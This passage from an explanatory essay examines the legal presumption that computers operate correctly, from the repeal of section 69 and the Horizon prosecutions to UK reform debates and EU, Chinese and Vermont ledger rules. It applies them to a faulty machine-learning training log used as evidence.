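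The rules differ in how strong the opponent's evidence must be. Some presumptions hold until the opponent proves the opposite. The English presumption is easier to rebut, because it stops applying once there is evidence that the computer may have been faulty. Someone without access to the computer may be unable to get even that evidence.

### Section 69 and its repeal

English law once made the party relying on the computer show that it worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A computer-produced document was not admissible as evidence of its contents unless the party offering it showed two things:

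- there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate
- the computer was operating properly at all relevant times, or any fault did not affect the document

In July 1995, the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to complain about this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the official called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order. The official warned that prosecutions of subpostmasters, who run local post offices, might otherwise fail on technical requirements.

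In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Its report relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000. Since then, criminal courts have applied a common-law presumption (one established by judges, not by statute) that the computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If the opponent shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that the software was working.

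Section 69 was weaker in practice than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerized tills were working, even though the detective was not a computer expert. A Post Office employee might have satisfied the same test by saying that the branch terminals seemed fine. Bringing back section 69 would therefore not guarantee that anyone seriously examined the software.

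Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption also applies in civil cases, which would include most disputes over training data. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil provision in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. Computer Weekly treats the presumption as applying in civil cases.

### What went wrong with Horizon

Horizon was the Post Office's accounting system, built by Fujitsu. It recorded sales and cash at each branch, and subpostmasters were responsible for any shortfall. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of evidence from Horizon.

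One Horizon fault is named after Dalmellington, a town in Scotland. In 2015, a subpostmaster there entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, so the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 that the branch had never received.

If the four entries had stayed exactly as Horizon wrote them, a hash chain over the accounts would have verified and a timestamp would have shown the right day, even though the entries were wrong. The error came from the software, not from a typing mistake of the kind the Law Commission had in mind, and it might not be obvious in a busy branch.

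The same thing can happen in a training run without any dishonesty. Suppose a fault in the data-loading program feeds the toy model (1, 5) at step 3, while the logging program copies the planned batch, (1, 3), from a schedule:

| Step | w before | Batch in the log | Batch the machine used | w after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 0.92 |
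| 3 | 0.92 | (1, 3) | (1, 5) | 1.328 |
| 4 | 1.328 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 1.1968 |

The developer hashes and timestamps the log on the day the run ends, and nobody changes it afterward. The log has integrity and the right origin, and its last entry matches the released model, but it is wrong about the third batch. Replay would reveal the error, because training on (1, 3) from 0.92 gives 1.128, not 1.328.

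People other than the subpostmasters could also write to their Horizon accounts. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords on 11 February 2026 that Fujitsu had an office dedicated to altering their balances (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). A digest held outside the company could have exposed changes to old entries, but it would not have exposed a new entry that Fujitsu staff added in a subpostmaster's name, because the operator of a hash chain can append any entry to it.

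### Disclosure and the circular burden

The subpostmasters could rebut the presumption only with evidence that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. According to Computer Weekly, the party without access to the computer had to say how it was unreliable, while the other side, which had access, had no similar duty to reveal the computer's weaknesses. In an earlier Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a member said that the Post Office had disclosed no error logs for 18 years before 2019. Most computer systems of any size routinely keep such logs.

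Green argues in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material* that courts helped to conceal the problem. He describes secret hearings at which Post Office lawyers argued that disclosing material about Horizon would not be in the public interest.

English prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defense. In 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 Horizon convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Defenders of the presumption can therefore argue that the problem was the lack of disclosure, since defendants were always allowed to rebut the presumption. If the Post Office had disclosed its records of known faults, defendants could have raised enough doubt to make it prove that Horizon worked.

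That is probably true, but the two failures are hard to separate. Because the law assumed that the system worked, defendants who asked for error logs had to explain why the logs were relevant, and they needed the logs to do that. The presumption also gave the prosecutor little reason to investigate its own software, since it could win without investigating. Some judges seem to have treated the presumption as stronger than it was. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords about June Tooby, a postmistress who defended herself in a case involving Capture, the system before Horizon. She gave reasons why the computer was wrong, and by his account the judge dismissed them out of hand.

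### Attempts at reform

The Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence on 21 January 2025, which closed on 15 April. It asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose in criminal cases and how hard it was to rebut. Any reform, it proposed, should cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely captures:

| Inside the reform | Outside it |
| --- | --- |
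| accounting programs such as Horizon | text messages, emails and social media posts |
| automated detection of fraud or plagiarism | digital photographs and video |
| automated reports based on records entered into devices | breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports |

Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told the Law Gazette that the line might be tricky to draw, since even simple devices may contain a layer of software. A training log would be a difficult case. Its parameter values are plainly software output. A stored copy of the training text looks more like captured data, but a program has selected, cut and shuffled that text before the log records it. The error in the faulty toy log arose at that stage.

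PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the call, proposed three levels of scrutiny instead of a single dividing line. Complex probabilistic systems such as AI would get the most scrutiny, semi-automated technologies less, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules the least. The proposal would also move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wanted parties to show that a system worked, using assurance, regular review and disclosure of the technical standards it applied.

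Governments of both main parties had resisted a change on practical grounds. Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords who has pressed for reform, read out statements by a Conservative minister in April 2024 and a Labour minister in December 2024. Both ministers warned that nearly every case now involves computer evidence and that changing the rule would cause delays. She replied that if such evidence is so common, it is even more important that it not be above the law.

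Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, proposed an amendment on the issue to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first version, Amendment 61, would have restored section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported it, partly because AI and deepfakes might appear in criminal cases. In the February debate, the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she thought section 69 was too broad now that evidence includes text messages and printed medical records, and said restoring it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She viewed convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence differently.

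Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned on 10 March with a narrower one, Amendment 21, whose text is in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. It would also have required rules of court to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. Routine text messages would usually have been admitted without technical evidence, which answers much of the minister's objection.

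Lord Arbuthnot said in the debate that Levitt seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than through the Bill. He also said she had written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that the criminal courts in those countries had not stopped functioning.

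Kidron asked how a victim of a computer error could make a case "without having proper access to the system". Amendment 21 did not guarantee such access, because it left the opportunity to challenge to be set by the rules.

After the minister's reply, Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, saying much would depend on the detail of the rules and guidance for prosecutors. The Bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026, the text of which is dated 8 May (UK Parliament, 2026). Reform of the presumption now depends mainly on the promised rules, and it is unclear when they will take effect. Arbuthnot had asked for matching changes in civil cases and conceded that the planned approach "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming computers reliable.

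Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal. By June 2026, an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

### Narrower presumptions for timestamps and ledgers

The Law Gazette suggests that blockchains could make computer records even harder to question, because mathematics would make their "black boxes" theoretically unchallengeable. A blockchain is a hash-chained ledger that many computers keep jointly, so it protects entries only from later changes. The European Union, China and the US state of Vermont have all written rules for such records that account for this limit in different ways.

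Under Article 41 of the EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a court must presume that the date and time on a qualified electronic timestamp are accurate and that the stamped data have not changed since. A timestamp is qualified if it meets the regulation's technical requirements and comes from a provider that a national authority supervises. An ordinary timestamp is admissible but does not get this presumption.

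A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers. Article 45k creates a presumption that the records in such a ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, so a developer could not get the presumption for its own hash chain by following the same design. The ledger must also establish where its records came from, but the presumption covers only order and integrity.

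Neither EU presumption covers whether the data is true. If a developer timestamps a false log on 1 March, the court presumes that the log existed on that date. An opponent can accept that and still use ordinary evidence to show that the log was wrong from the start.

Under Article 16 of the 2021 rules on online litigation from China's Supreme People's Court, a court may find that data stored on a blockchain has not been altered since it was put there if a technical check finds that the data matches. The opposing party can overturn this finding with sufficient contrary evidence. If there is a reasonable objection, the court considers the factors listed in Article 17, including whether the party offering the data has an interest in the storage platform and used technical means to interfere with the process.

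Under Article 18, if the opponent gives evidence or reasons for thinking that the data were false before they were stored, the court must look into it. The court may require the party relying on the data to prove that they were authentic before storage, and it considers their source, how they were generated and whether a third party witnessed the process. If that party can neither prove this nor give a reasonable explanation, and no other evidence supports the data, the court does not accept them as authentic. Article 19 allows both sides to bring in experts and lets the court order an expert examination.

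Vermont's 2016 statute, section 1913 of Title 12, lets a blockchain record into evidence without a live witness if a qualified person swears to details such as when the record entered the blockchain. The court then presumes that the record is authentic, that it entered the blockchain at the time shown, and that the person shown as recording it did so. The statute expressly excludes the truthfulness of the record's contents from these presumptions.

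Under the Vermont statute, the opponent must produce evidence against the presumed authenticity, time or identity, but the party relying on the record must still persuade the court that it is accurate. The statute's definition requires a decentralized ledger, so a log on a developer's own server would not qualify. If the developer put only the log's digest on a public blockchain, the presumption would arguably cover the digest, and the developer would have to connect the digest to the log by comparing hashes.

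### The faulty training log under each rule

Suppose a developer offers as evidence the log that wrongly lists (1, 3) as the third batch. The developer registered the log as each legal system requires, on the day the run ended.

| Rule | What the court presumes, or may find | Who has to prove what about the third batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English presumption | the computer that produced the log was working | the opponent must show that it may have been faulty; the developer must then prove that it was working |
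| EU timestamp | the time of the stamp, and no change since | no presumption about the batch, so the usual burden of proof applies |
| EU ledger | the order of the records, and no change since | the same |
| Chinese rules | no change since the log went onto the blockchain | the opponent must give reasons for doubt; the court may then make the developer prove that the log was authentic before storage |
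| Vermont statute | authenticity, time of recording and identity of the recorder | the developer must persuade the court if it relies on the log as accurate |

Nobody altered this log, its recorded time is correct and the developer did record it, so everything that the EU, Chinese and Vermont rules presume about it is true. Only the English presumption misleads the court, because it assumes that the faulty software was working. If the developer had lied instead, even the English presumption should not protect the entry, because a computer can work perfectly while recording a false description that an employee typed into it.

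The narrower rules help an opponent less than the table may suggest. Without access to the run, she may be unable to give a Chinese court convincing reasons for doubt, or to answer a Vermont developer's engineer who testifies that the logging program was reliable. To test the third batch properly, she would need:

- the code of the training, data-loading and logging programs, in the versions that ran
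- the settings, the seeds and the batch itself
- the checkpoint before the step, with the optimizer state, and the one after it
- the error logs, including any crashes and restarts
- suitable hardware, or supervised time on the developer's own

This is a lot to ask for, but it need not include the whole run. For the 2-billion-parameter model in the earlier storage example, the full state at one step is about 24 gigabytes, so the states before and after a disputed step would fit on an ordinary laptop. Choosing the step is harder, because the opponent needs the error logs and the log's index of the data to know where to look. She should be able to pick the steps herself.

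Replay would still miss the forgery that lists (2, 2.88) in place of (1, 3). To detect it, she would need evidence other than the arithmetic, such as the storage system's record of which files the training program opened, or testimony from the people who assembled the data. The error logs in the Horizon cases were this kind of evidence, and checking the stored accounts could not have replaced them.

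If the developer objects that the code and data are trade secrets, a protective order can address much of that concern, and the expert could run the test on the developer's premises. A zero-knowledge proof of the disputed step would reveal even less, but it could not replace the error logs.

A presumption that the logging software is correct would be easier to defend if it applied only when the developer had kept the relevant checkpoints and error logs and let the other side's expert examine them. If the developer has deleted them, an opponent cannot rerun the training step from the developer's records. A court that still presumed the software correct would put that opponent in much the same position as the subpostmasters.
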